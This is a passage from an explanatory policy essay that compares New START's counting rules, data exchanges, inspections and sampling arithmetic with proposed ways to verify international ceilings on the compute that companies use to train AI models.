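New START counted ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, but a party could build a long-range weapon that was none of these. If one party saw a new kind of strategic weapon emerging, Article V let it raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint committee. The article did not stop the other party from deploying the weapon in the meantime. Russia took the position in its ratification law that the two sides should agree on how to count such a weapon before either deployed it, while the United States held that it could deploy first.

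Russia was then thinking of American long-range conventional missiles. By 2018 it had more to gain from a narrow reading, since it was developing a nuclear-powered torpedo (Poseidon), a nuclear-powered cruise missile (Burevestnik) and a glider that rides on an ICBM (Avangard). In its letter to the lawmakers, Russia said all three fell outside the treaty. It later accepted that Avangard counted because its rocket was an ICBM, and showed the system to American inspectors in November 2019. Russia held that adding Poseidon would require an amendment.

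Vaddi and Acton expect that any attempt to use Article V would have ended in deadlock. Under their proposal, a new kind of weapon with strategic range would count automatically unless the parties had exempted it by name, and the parties would negotiate only how to inspect it. Each side would also declare every year any weapons in development that might qualify. The clause would cover only weapons that appeared after the treaty negotiations, so that neither side could use it to reopen an argument it had lost in them.

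A compute ceiling would need a clause at least this strong, because chip designs change every year or two. If the rules listed chips by model, Developer A could buy next year's model without adding to its total. The rules could instead count any processor above a stated speed from the day it left the factory. Each processor would count at its maker's advertised peak speed until the parties agreed on its value in H100-equivalents. A list of exemptions could cover devices such as phones.

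### Whose chips are they?

Some leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their chips from cloud companies. If Developer A used 100,000 chips but owned only 60,000 of them, a count by ownership would add the other 40,000 to the cloud company's total, even though the cloud company trained nothing. Drafters could instead count each chip-hour toward the total of the customer whose job used it, or toward the owner's total if no customer was identified. This would give the cloud company a reason to identify its customers.

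A customer can also split into several. If Developer A became four companies and each claimed a ceiling of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, they could train with 2 × 10^27 between them. The remedy suggested by the Lisbon Protocol is to make successors share the old limit. But the drafters should fix the shares in advance, because four rival companies are unlikely to agree on them more easily than Russia and Ukraine did.

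Two independent developers could also pool their limits. Developer A could use its whole yearly allowance on one model and then hand the model to Developer B, which would use another 5 × 10^26 FLOP on it. Neither would exceed its yearly total. A limit on the largest run would catch this only if the compute already used on the model counted toward the new owner's run.

An exception like Britain's would be more dangerous for chips than for missiles, because a company could ship 10,000 chips to a country outside the agreement and rent them back over the internet the same day. The drafters would therefore have to count remote use wherever the chips are. A clause protecting arrangements "existing at the time of signature" would also give companies a reason to sign long supply contracts just before the ceiling took effect.

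### Evidence that a chip has left

Suppose the regulator counts every chip at peak speed, so that 16,000 H100-equivalents use up Developer A's ceiling. The company has to show that its other 84,000 have left the training count. It says it has sold 10,000, scrapped 4,000, switched off 10,000 and set aside 60,000 to serve users. The third column below gives the training each group could do in a year at 40% utilisation if the claim about it were false.

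| Claim | Chips | Hidden training, FLOP a year | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 10,000 | 1.25 × 10^26 | The buyer accepts the charge, inspectors find the chips at the new site, and the seller does not rent them back |
| Scrapped | 4,000 | 5 × 10^25 | Inspectors match the serial numbers and watch the processors being crushed |
| Switched off | 10,000 | 1.25 × 10^26 | Power and network cables are out, and seals are unbroken at each visit |
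| Serving users | 60,000 | 7.5 × 10^26 | A physical change that inspectors can see, plus a meter |

When a chip is sold, the safest rule is to count it toward the seller's total until it is added to the buyer's, so that every chip always counts toward someone's total. If the buyer is outside the agreement, the chip should stay in the seller's total because no one else can take it on. Scrapping a chip is the only way to remove it from the totals that needs no later check. The processor itself should be scrapped, much as New START treated a missile's first stage as the missile, because a company can throw away a server and keep the chips.

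A chip in storage is like an empty silo. New START counted empty silos toward its limit of 800, and a second, larger ceiling on all of a developer's chips could likewise count idle chips, even while their seals were intact.

In this example, the chips that serve users are like the converted B-52s. They are the same hardware as the training chips, and the company needs most of their capabilities for its lawful business. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, whereas a much smaller group can answer a user. Developer A could therefore remove the fast links between groups of servers, which would make a large training run much slower, just as a narrower tube keeps out a missile. Inspectors would have to see for themselves that the links were gone. If the company kept its racks closed to protect trade secrets, inspectors could no more confirm the removal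 than the Russians could confirm a conversion by looking at a steel cover.

Even then the evidence would be incomplete, because each group of servers could still train smaller models and produce practice attempts or synthetic data for a large one. Engineers are also finding ways to train with less communication between chips. The meter would have to record the work that the missing links did not prevent.

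The American argument that inspections make up for reversibility is also weaker here. A submarine tube that the Navy secretly restored would still be there when inspectors next came, but Developer A could switch its 60,000 chips to training and back between visits. Vaddi and Acton's rule for new bombers would help if it applied for a year at a time. A company could move a serving chip into the training count on any day, but the chip would then count at peak speed until the year ended, so the company would gain nothing by declaring it a serving chip again the following week.

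## Declaring the total: data exchanges, notifications and serial numbers

Once two governments have agreed what counts and toward whose total, each has to tell the other what it has. In 1972 the Soviet government refused to do this. By 2011 the United States and Russia were sending each other lists of individual missiles with serial numbers. Such lists are easier to check than a bare total, because a government that falsifies one line usually has to falsify others to match.

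### From ten numbers to lists of bases

During SALT I the Soviet side refused to give figures for its own forces, so the negotiators used American figures for them. The Interim Agreement contains no number for Soviet silos, and the 1,618 in most accounts is an American estimate. In SALT II the Soviet Union agreed to provide figures, and a memorandum of June 1979 declared each side's forces in ten numbers. The two governments were to update these numbers at regular sessions of the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint committee for questions about the SALT agreements.

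American satellites had already counted the silos and submarines, so the ten numbers added little to what Washington knew about Soviet forces. They were more useful for checking whether both sides were counting the same things. The text of *SALT II* settles several doubtful cases by name. It excludes 177 only partly dismantled American launchers for the retired Atlas and Titan I missiles, and the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber. The two sides also used different names for the same missiles, so the text gives both names for every MIRVed type. The Soviet RS-18, for example, was the SS-19 to Americans.

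The memorandum gave no locations. If the Soviet Union had declared 1,398 ICBM launchers and American analysts had counted 1,410, the declaration would not have shown which twelve were in dispute. START I's memorandum, with figures for September 1990, listed the missiles, launchers, bombers and attributed warheads at each base, so an analyst could compare the figure for a single base with a photograph of it. It also listed the contents of depots, repair plants and test ranges. The parties updated it every six months and notified each other of changes in between.

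### What the parties exchanged under New START

New START kept the six-monthly data exchange and made it more detailed. Every missile and heavy bomber had to carry a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, whereas START I had required one only for mobile ICBMs. The parties also exchanged lists of the number of warheads on individual missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. START I had not needed such lists because it counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile.

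Between exchanges, each side sent notifications through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, an office with a direct link to its counterpart. The owner had five days after most changes to report them, but some notices were due in advance. Russia had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and to report again when the missile arrived at its destination. The warning let American analysts point a satellite at the right place, and partly replaced the American monitors who had watched the factory gate under START I.

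The parties also exchanged telemetry recordings from up to five missile tests a year. START I had required them to share nearly all their telemetry, but New START set no limits on new types of missile, so its parties needed less of it.

The two governments exchanged full data 24 times from early 2011 to September 2022. By early 2023, when Russia stopped sending its data, they had also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by the State Department's count, or about six a day.

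### One missile's trip to the depot

Suppose a base has 50 silos, each holding a missile with three warheads, and a repair depot holds 12 spare missiles. Missile 0417 needs repair. Its crew takes it out of the silo, sends it to the depot and later puts it back with only two warheads.

| Event | Deployed missiles at the base | Warheads on them | Silos | Spare missiles at the base | Spare missiles at the depot |
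|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 50 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 12 |
| 0417 leaves its silo | 49 | 147 | 50 | 1 | 12 |
| 0417 arrives at the depot | 49 | 147 | 50 | 0 | 13 |
| 0417 returns to the base | 49 | 147 | 50 | 1 | 12 |
| 0417 goes back into its silo | 50 | 149 | 50 | 0 | 12 |

While the missile is away, the owner's national totals fall by one deployed missile and three warheads, but the empty silo still counts. Each row also has the same number of missiles, 62. For a whole country, the rule is

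missiles now = missiles at the last exchange + missiles produced − missiles launched or eliminated.

Now suppose the government reports that 0417 has gone to the depot but leaves it in the silo, so that it can keep three warheads outside its declared total. The depot's list must then show 13 missiles, including 0417, although only 12 are there. An inspector at the depot could ask to see 0417, and an inspector at the base could ask to look into the silo. The government could put a forged 0417 label on one of the 12 missiles at the depot, but then that missile's own number would be missing. It could instead bring in a thirteenth missile from elsewhere, but that would leave a gap for inspectors to find at another site.

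The method cannot by itself detect missiles that were never declared. If the government had hidden 20 missiles before the first exchange, or built them in a secret factory, they would have no entries and its declarations would still balance. The lists help only if someone sees one of the hidden missiles. That missile would have no valid serial number, so the government could not claim that it was part of the declared total.

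### What the public saw

Under START I, either government could publish the figures for each base and type, but had to keep map coordinates and site diagrams confidential. Under New START, the two governments published only three totals for each side and kept the rest between themselves. The United States also chose to release a breakdown of its own forces, but Russia did not. American officials had a list of Russia's missiles by base, while outside analysts could only estimate its contents.

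A complete list of warhead locations is also a list of targets, so a government may hesitate to give it to the other party before it knows whether the agreement will last. Keeping the list from the public does not address this fear, because the other party would still have it.

### Declaring an entry without revealing it

Arms control researchers have proposed that governments get around this problem by exchanging their declarations in scrambled form and revealing only the entries that inspectors choose to check. The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice work out the text from its fingerprint or find another text with the same fingerprint.

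In the example below, the location of each silo is already known but its contents are secret. The owner writes down what each silo holds, adds a random number and gives the other side only the fingerprints. (These fingerprints are invented and shortened.)

| Silo | Entry the owner keeps | Fingerprint the other side receives |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Missile 0417, 3 warheads, random number 88214095 | 7c1e… |
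| 15 | Missile 0388, 1 warhead, random number 10593327 | b240… |
| 16 | Missile 0402, 2 warheads, random number 64170258 | 19fa… |

Suppose inspectors choose silo 15. The owner shows them the middle entry, and they run it through the hash function themselves. If the result is b240…, this is the entry the owner made at the time of the exchange, and the inspectors can count the warheads. If the owner has since added a warhead and now claims to have declared two all along, the fingerprint will not match. The entries for silos 14 and 16 stay secret.

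The random numbers prevent guessing. Without them, the other side could run "Missile 0388, 1 warhead" and every similar phrase through the hash function until one gave b240…. A computer could do this in a fraction of a second. In practice the random numbers would be much longer than these.

Another way of locking the entries lets the other side check that they add up to the declared total, which fingerprints of this kind don't allow. A toy version uses small numbers. For each silo, the owner picks a random number, multiplies 2 to the power of the warhead count by 3 to the power of the random number, divides by 23 and hands over only the remainder. With 3, 1 and 2 warheads and random numbers 4, 2 and 3, the remainders are 4, 18 and 16. The owner then reveals that the warheads add up to 6 and the random numbers to 9. The other side multiplies the three remainders to get 1,152, which leaves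 2 when divided by 23. It then calculates 2^6 × 3^9, which is 1,259,712 and also leaves 2. The declared total is therefore consistent with the locked entries, and the owner hasn't revealed how many warheads any one silo holds.

Anyone could break the toy version by trial and error, so a real version would use numbers hundreds of digits long. It would also need a proof that no entry is negative. Otherwise the owner could declare a fictitious silo holding minus three warheads to lower the total.

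Secrecy also makes it harder to follow a missile between sites. Until the owner opens both entries, the other side cannot tell whether the missile that left a base in March is the one that reached a depot in April. Two governments might therefore prefer to declare serial numbers and sites openly and lock only the warhead counts.

### Registers of chips

The nearest equivalent for compute would be a register of AI chips. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes an international non-profit to keep one. Each chip would get a unique identifier when it is made, and the non-profit would record the chip's details and owner. This works for new chips, but for the millions already in use, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records and compulsory reporting with satellite images, electricity data, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers.

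The most detailed plan for such a register is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay defending the project's recommended course, "Plan A", lists the duties the plan would create. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres that house the chips would register with their government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI systems would also enter basic facts, such as the size of each training run, in a public database.

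Some critics called the register a surveillance state. The essay compares it to US regulation of medicines such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies bear most of the burden. Phones and laptops would stay outside the register. An H100 costs about $40,000, and by the plan's estimate, training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. The comparison answers the worry about private citizens fairly well. Companies, however, might want to lock some of their entries, since a register would show rivals or foreign governments how much computing power they have and where.

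Serial numbers would allow the same cross-checks on chips as on missiles. Suppose Developer A declares 100,000 chips in March, then reports buying 20,000 and scrapping 4,000 by September. Its September declaration should be 116,000. If the chipmaker's records show 25,000 chips going to Developer A over the same months, the two companies' records differ by 5,000 chips. This evidence is in one respect better than what the treaties offered, because the two records come from separate companies. A government could still cheat by ordering both companies to alter their books, so a foreign government would want to see the factory's own records.

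Those records leave more room for error than a missile factory's do. A chip factory prints many processors on each silicon wafer, and some of them fail. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 processors on each. If 65% of the processors work, it has 390,000 good ones. If it reports that only 60% work, it can declare 360,000 and hide the other 30,000. Inspectors would also have to count the rejects and see them destroyed.

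The number of chips is another difficulty. New START's parties exchanged about six notifications a day for two arsenals, while Developer A alone has at least 50 times as many chips as the two countries had missiles. Companies would probably have to report chips by the shipment or server rack and include the serial numbers. A chip could also report its rough location using a secret key stored inside it, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

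The register should list each chip's model, and an agreed table should be used to convert the models into H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI converts chips by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. A regulator who compared 16-bit speeds could get a different total for the same chips.

### How many chips a register could cover

Five companies could declare most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Much less is publicly known about individual sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up only 10–20% of global AI supercomputer capacity.

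The AI Futures Project is far more optimistic. It estimates that two cooperating governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text. Most chips are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of chip designers and factories. Each government would then move its chips into licensed data centres that the other could audit.

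Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, give a figure of about 99% for the share of AI computing power in data centres large enough to declare. This is a slightly different quantity. Both numbers are forecasts of how a search would go, and nobody has tried such a search.

The part of the estimate that rests on customer records looks weakest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The seller's records for these chips list the wrong buyer and often the wrong country. This does not invalidate the estimate, because a smuggled chip in a giant Chinese data centre is as visible from above as a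 legal one, and the Chinese government could declare it. But if China hid some of these chips in smaller buildings, American officials could not work out from Nvidia's sales records how many were missing.

China's total is roughly 2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's figures, so the untracked 1.5% would be about 30,000. The AI Futures Project considers a gap of that proportion tolerable, calculating that a secret programme using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. The gap is larger relative to one company's ceiling. At 40% utilisation, 30,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, which is three-quarters of Developer A's allowance.

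### Holdings and use

Even a perfect register would record only who owned each chip and where it was. It would list rented chips under the cloud company, as Epoch AI does in its estimates, not the developer using them. To learn whether Developer A stayed within its yearly ceiling, a regulator would also need a declaration of what the chips did.

Such a declaration could be checked by adding up the declared uses and comparing the sum with the chip-hours available. In half a year, 100,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours. If Developer A declares 140 million for training, 250 million for serving customers and 30 million for repairs and idle time, 18 million are unexplained. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5% of the yearly allowance.

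Developer A could close the gap by adding 18 million hours to its figure for customers. A sale of chips leaves a second record with the seller, and a customer's bill is a similar second record of the hours that Developer A sells. But the company's own log is the only record of the hours it says it spent running models for its own staff.

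## Checking a declared total by inspecting a sample

New START's data exchanges gave a warhead count for every deployed missile, but only an inspection could confirm the count. Neither government would open its whole arsenal to inspectors, so each let the other pick a few missiles a year to inspect at short notice.

### Inside a Type One inspection

New START called a visit to a base with deployed missiles or bombers a Type One inspection. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* lays down the procedure in great detail, including how many flashlights the inspectors could bring (ten). For a missile in a silo, it went like this:

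1. The inspectors flew to an agreed airport. Within four hours of landing, their leader told the hosts which base they wanted to visit.
2. Within an hour of hearing this, the hosts had to freeze the base. Nothing large enough to hold a missile could leave. Crews could not open closed silo doors, or start adding or removing re-entry vehicles.
3. At the base, the hosts told the inspectors how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile.
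4. The hosts took them to its silo, where a satellite navigation receiver confirmed that it was the right one. The reading had to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south.
5. The inspectors watched, normally from within 50 metres, as the silo door opened. If the crew took the front section of the missile elsewhere, the inspectors followed the vehicle and kept it in sight.
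6. The crew covered each re-entry vehicle, usually in a closed room. The inspectors had already searched the room for spare re-entry vehicles, and they watched or sealed its exits in the meantime.
7. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from no more than five metres away and count the covered shapes. Afterwards they could search the room again, in case the crew had taken a re-entry vehicle off.

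The hosts had to declare how many warheads each missile carried before they knew which one the inspectors would open, and the freeze kept them from changing the load afterwards.

The covers protected the design of the warheads, but a roomy cover could also hide a second re-entry vehicle. The annex therefore let inspectors measure hard covers before the crew fitted them. START I's inspectors probably had the same worry. According to a U.S. Department of Defense document, they took extra measurements of the cover on the SS-25, a Russian single-warhead missile, matching those from a demonstration at a Russian base in February 2006.

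If the hosts said that an object on the front section other than a re-entry vehicle was not nuclear, they could choose to prove it with a neutron detector. The reading had to be no higher than the average background count plus four times its square root, so with a background of 100 counts the limit was 140. Random variation alone would almost never push a reading above that. The detectors were not used to count re-entry vehicles, since each of those counted as a warhead whatever was inside.

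New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association. Up to ten could be Type One and up to eight Type Two, which covered depots and other places with only non-deployed weapons. START I had allowed 28 a year. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, each Type One inspection combined a check of the declared data with a count of re-entry vehicles, which had required two separate visits under START I. If each Type One inspection counts as two, the New START total is also 28. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, American inspectors also had only 35 Russian sites to cover under New START, compared with 70 sites in four countries under START I. On average, inspectors could visit each site about once every two years under New START and once every two and a half years under START I.

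Both governments used almost all of their quotas until the pandemic halted inspections in March 2020. The State Department counts 328 inspections by the two sides together, compared with 324 for nine years at 36 a year.

Each side used satellites to count the other's silos and watch its bases between inspections, and the images could help it choose which base to inspect. A satellite might also have photographed a convoy hurrying out of a base just after the inspectors had named it.

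Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the negotiations, expected the inspections to deter cheating. *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports his Senate testimony that each side would know the other had a significant ability to uncover discrepancies.

### What ten checks can find

Suppose a government has 400 deployed missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors pick ten missiles at random, the chance that they miss all 40 is

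(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (351/391) ≈ 0.34.

Inspectors therefore find at least one overloaded missile about 66% of the time. If only four missiles carry extra warheads, that falls to about 10%.

| Overloaded missiles out of 400 | Chance that ten checks find at least one | Extra warheads, at one per missile | Share of the 1,550 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 4 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 40% | 20 | 1.3% |
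| 40 | 66% | 40 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 95% | 100 | 6.5% |

Ten checks are unlikely to find a small violation, such as four extra warheads, but one that size would hardly change anyone's war plans. A hundred extra warheads might, but inspectors would probably find one of the missiles carrying them in the first year.

If the government keeps its four overloaded missiles for five years and the inspectors open a new random sample of ten each year, their chance of finding at least one rises to about 40%. To reach 95% in a single year, they would have to open about 210 of the 400 missiles, which neither government would have accepted.

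Random checks are less likely to catch a government that puts many extra warheads on a few missiles. Twelve missiles with room for nine more warheads each could carry 108 extra, or 7% of the limit. Ten random checks would find one of the twelve only about 27% of the time.

Inspectors had to choose a base before they could choose a missile, so real inspections were not a simple random sample. Suppose the 400 missiles stand at eight bases, 50 at each, and all 40 overloaded ones are at the same base. Inspectors who visit every base once and open one missile at each have an 80% chance of finding an overloaded one, which is better than with ten random picks. They could do better still if satellite images had shown unusual activity at that base.

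But inspectors could not reach some missiles on any given day. The freeze covered a submarine only if it was already in the waters off its base, and a mobile launcher only if it was in its basing area. If the 40 overloaded missiles were on submarines that stayed at sea during every visit, the inspectors would have no chance of finding one. The ten visits also had to cover bomber bases, so inspectors could end up checking missiles fewer than ten times a year.

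Sampling a list also can't find a missile that is not on it. Inspectors went only to declared sites, so they could have opened all 400 missiles without learning of any in an undeclared warehouse. To find those, each side had to rely on satellites and spies, which it could at least use to look for the launchers.

### Five hundred checks of a log

Inspectors could check Developer A's register of chips much as they checked missiles. They would name a data centre, bar anything from leaving, pick some racks and read the serial numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that governments could start such visits immediately, and that inspectors could install cameras to confirm that no chips leave between visits. To check a limit on training, inspectors would also need a record of what the chips did.

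Developer A's 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. Suppose the company logs each chip-hour as training, serving customers or something else, and falsely labels 1% of them to hide training. At 40% utilisation, those 8.76 million chip-hours would provide about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden training, or 2.5% of the yearly ceiling. If inspectors pick 500 chip-hours at random and establish what each was used for, the chance that they miss every false entry is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

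When 1% of the missiles were overloaded, ten checks found an overloaded one only 10% of the time. Inspectors of the log do better because they check 500 entries. It hardly matters that the log has 876 million entries while there were only 400 missiles, because for a given number of checks, the chance of finding a false entry depends on the share of entries that are false.

If Developer A mislabels 0.1% of its chip-hours, 500 random checks have about a 61% chance of finding none of the mislabeled hours. The developer then hides 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 0.25% of its ceiling but more than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow in any single run. Random checks of a log therefore work better for enforcing a yearly total than a low per-run threshold, because an error too small to matter for the yearly total may still conceal a forbidden run.

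The company must also be unable to change an entry after the inspectors pick it. At a missile base, the freeze prevented such changes. For a log, Developer A could hand over a fingerprint of every entry before the draw, using the hash functions described earlier for silos.

The 99% figure assumes that the log includes every chip-hour and that a check can recognise training. If Developer A leaves some chip-hours out of the log, no number of checks on the logged entries will reveal them. Inspectors would have to find the missing chip-hours by compute accounting.

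Checking more entries can make up for imperfect recognition if each check succeeds or fails independently. In that case, even if inspectors recognise mislabelled training only half the time, 500 checks catch at least one false entry 92% of the time. But the checks probably would not be independent, because a disguise that works against one check is likely to work against all of them, and then more checks would not help.

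False alarms are a smaller problem but a more frequent one. In this example, a sample of 500 would contain about five false entries. If the check wrongly flags 1% of accurate entries, it will flag about five of those too. Inspectors would need a slower, more reliable test to tell the false entries from the accurate ones.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Re-running work is the closest equivalent to opening a missile for inspection. As Baker and colleagues describe it, inspectors would choose random segments of a declared training run, repeat them on other chips and check whether the results roughly match. This requires the developer to save the model's parameters at the start of each segment, along with the code and data.

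Suppose Developer A declares a run of 10^26 FLOP in 10,000 segments, and 5% of the segments are false. Inspectors who re-run 50 segments chosen at random have a 92% chance of finding a false one. The re-runs take 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 15 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the developer had saved the run in only 1,000 longer segments, 50 checks would take about 146 days and be no more likely to find a false one. Shorter segments take less compute to check, but the developer has to store ten times as many copies of the model.

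Neither side would want the other to control the chips that do the re-running, because those chips would hold the developer's models and data. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster" that both sides secure. The inspectors' government would supply and operate the computers, while the developer's side would supervise the building that housed them and limit what information left it. Scher and Thiergart say this would be very difficult, and nobody has shown that it would work between rival governments.

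A developer might also forge records that pass the test without having done the declared work. Inspectors would need further tests to catch such forgeries, and researchers are still developing them. Re-running covers only declared work, so it can show that a run took place as described, but not that the same chips did nothing else.

### Taps and power meters

Inspectors could use devices outside the chips to look for work that the log omits. A network tap copies some of the data that servers send to each other, so that inspectors can compare the traffic with the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues propose that the tap record a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture this traffic and process it in a way both sides could trust. The method is at an early stage, and the gateway design is still schematic.

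Taps between servers can be fitted to existing data centres, but they miss much of the traffic between chips. To capture all of it, engineers would have to redesign hardware that manufacturers often package with the chips. The taps are also useless on encrypted data unless the developer shares the key. A developer would worry that someone might use a tap to spy on it or sabotage its work, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to agree on a simple design and take apart randomly chosen taps to check them.

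Power meters reveal less and are easier to accept. Large training runs alternate between heavy calculation and the exchange of results about once a second, which gives their power use a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's main supply could detect this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each observation lasted five minutes, so a meter that reported every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day. With a full day of observation, it caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise the researchers found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute.

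All the power data came from a computer model of a data centre. The meter detects training only by its rhythm of power use, so other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off. Kimpson and colleagues cite another experiment, using sensors on the chips, in which accuracy fell from 98.2% to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them.

A yearly ceiling also requires inspectors to know how much training took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a loose bound on the total, although re-running the declared work tightens that bound considerably. Power readings are therefore more useful for catching an undeclared run than for adding up a year's FLOP.

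Inspectors would have less to recognise if some chips could not take part in large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can pass in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips, which would have much the same effect as removing the fast links between servers. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code, so this check is the most like counting re-entry vehicles.

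### Chips that keep their own records

Security features built into chips could give inspectors the most detail. With "secure boot", a chip runs only approved system software. That software could record which code and data produced each model and sign the record with a secret key, so that the developer could not forge or delete entries. Inspectors would then have a complete log, which they could also use to recognise training.

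Some of this technology exists. Nvidia and other chip designers sell or have announced chips that can run a program on secret data without exposing the data, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. No existing version looks secure enough to rely on against a government. Baker and colleagues note that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these security features in 2024, and that individual researchers with small budgets have broken large companies' protections.

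The developer also has the chips in its own building, where it can tamper with them for years. A foreign government would have more reason for doubt if a company in the developer's country had designed them. Engineers cannot fix some flaws once a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. This approach is more plausible as a requirement for future chips than as a way to check the ones Developer A already has.

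### Auditors and staff

Until the technology matures, people would have to do most of the checking. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* and the AI Futures Project both rely on outside auditors, who could read job schedules and code, question engineers and compare the log with customers' bills. Of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include on-site inspectors but only three include re-running declared work. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. They also suggest temporary access to a company's code, so that inspectors can learn what known jobs look like on a power meter before trying to identify unknown ones.

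Auditing a sample of computing jobs could start sooner than any other method here, but it would also reveal the most confidential information. An auditor who can tell whether a job is training may also learn how the company trains its models. That may be acceptable when an American firm audits an American company under a confidentiality agreement, but it would be much harder to accept if the auditor worked for the Chinese government. Missile inspections also risked exposing secrets, but inspectors only needed to count re-entry vehicles, so putting a cover over each one was enough. Nobody has yet found an equally simple way to protect the details of a training run during an audit.

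Employees could help check a declaration without outsiders having to see everything. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff confidentially read some of what their employer has declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and report false statements anonymously, perhaps for a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. Governments and regulators have long used both methods. Whether they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or frightened those people are. A violation that needs 200 engineers is hard to keep secret, but one person might be able to mislabel 1% of a log without anyone else knowing.

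### Looking for chips outside the log

Intelligence agencies would have to look for data centres that nobody had declared. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably find undisguised sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main clue is cooling, because a site of that size might fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers usually found beside much larger buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

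The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin because it comes from one computer program that spots data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Agencies with better satellites may do better, but the estimate also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. According to the paper, if the owner is hiding it, nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

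A site at the lower end could add a quarter of Developer A's ceiling in a year, and one at the upper end could add two and a half times the ceiling. Several smaller sites might also train one model together, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings.

Electricity records, building permits, intercepted messages and informants could narrow the search. A government can use some of these without the other side's permission, but if it finds a hidden site this way, it may struggle to prove it to anyone else without revealing its sources. Hidden chips also have no equivalent of the launchers that helped people look for missiles. They need electricity, cooling and a network connection, which ordinary buildings also have.

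## Judging compliance, and what happens when the data stop

After inspectors have counted and analysts have compared the count with the declaration, someone still has to decide whether the other side kept to its limit. Under New START, each government judged the other's compliance, with no court or referee. The two could discuss doubts in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year. In the treaty's last six years the inspections ended, then the meetings and then the data, but the limits stayed in force. American officials had to keep judging Russia's warhead total with less and less evidence.

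### How the data stopped

Inspections had not resumed after the pandemic when the United States gave notice in August 2022 that it wanted to conduct one. Korda (2023), in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, writes that Russia responded by invoking a rarely used clause on temporary exemptions for all its facilities.

On 28 February 2023 Russia formally suspended the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. Putin said Russia would not return unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. He later said Russia would still keep to the numerical limits. The United States withheld its own data from 1 March and its notifications from 1 June.

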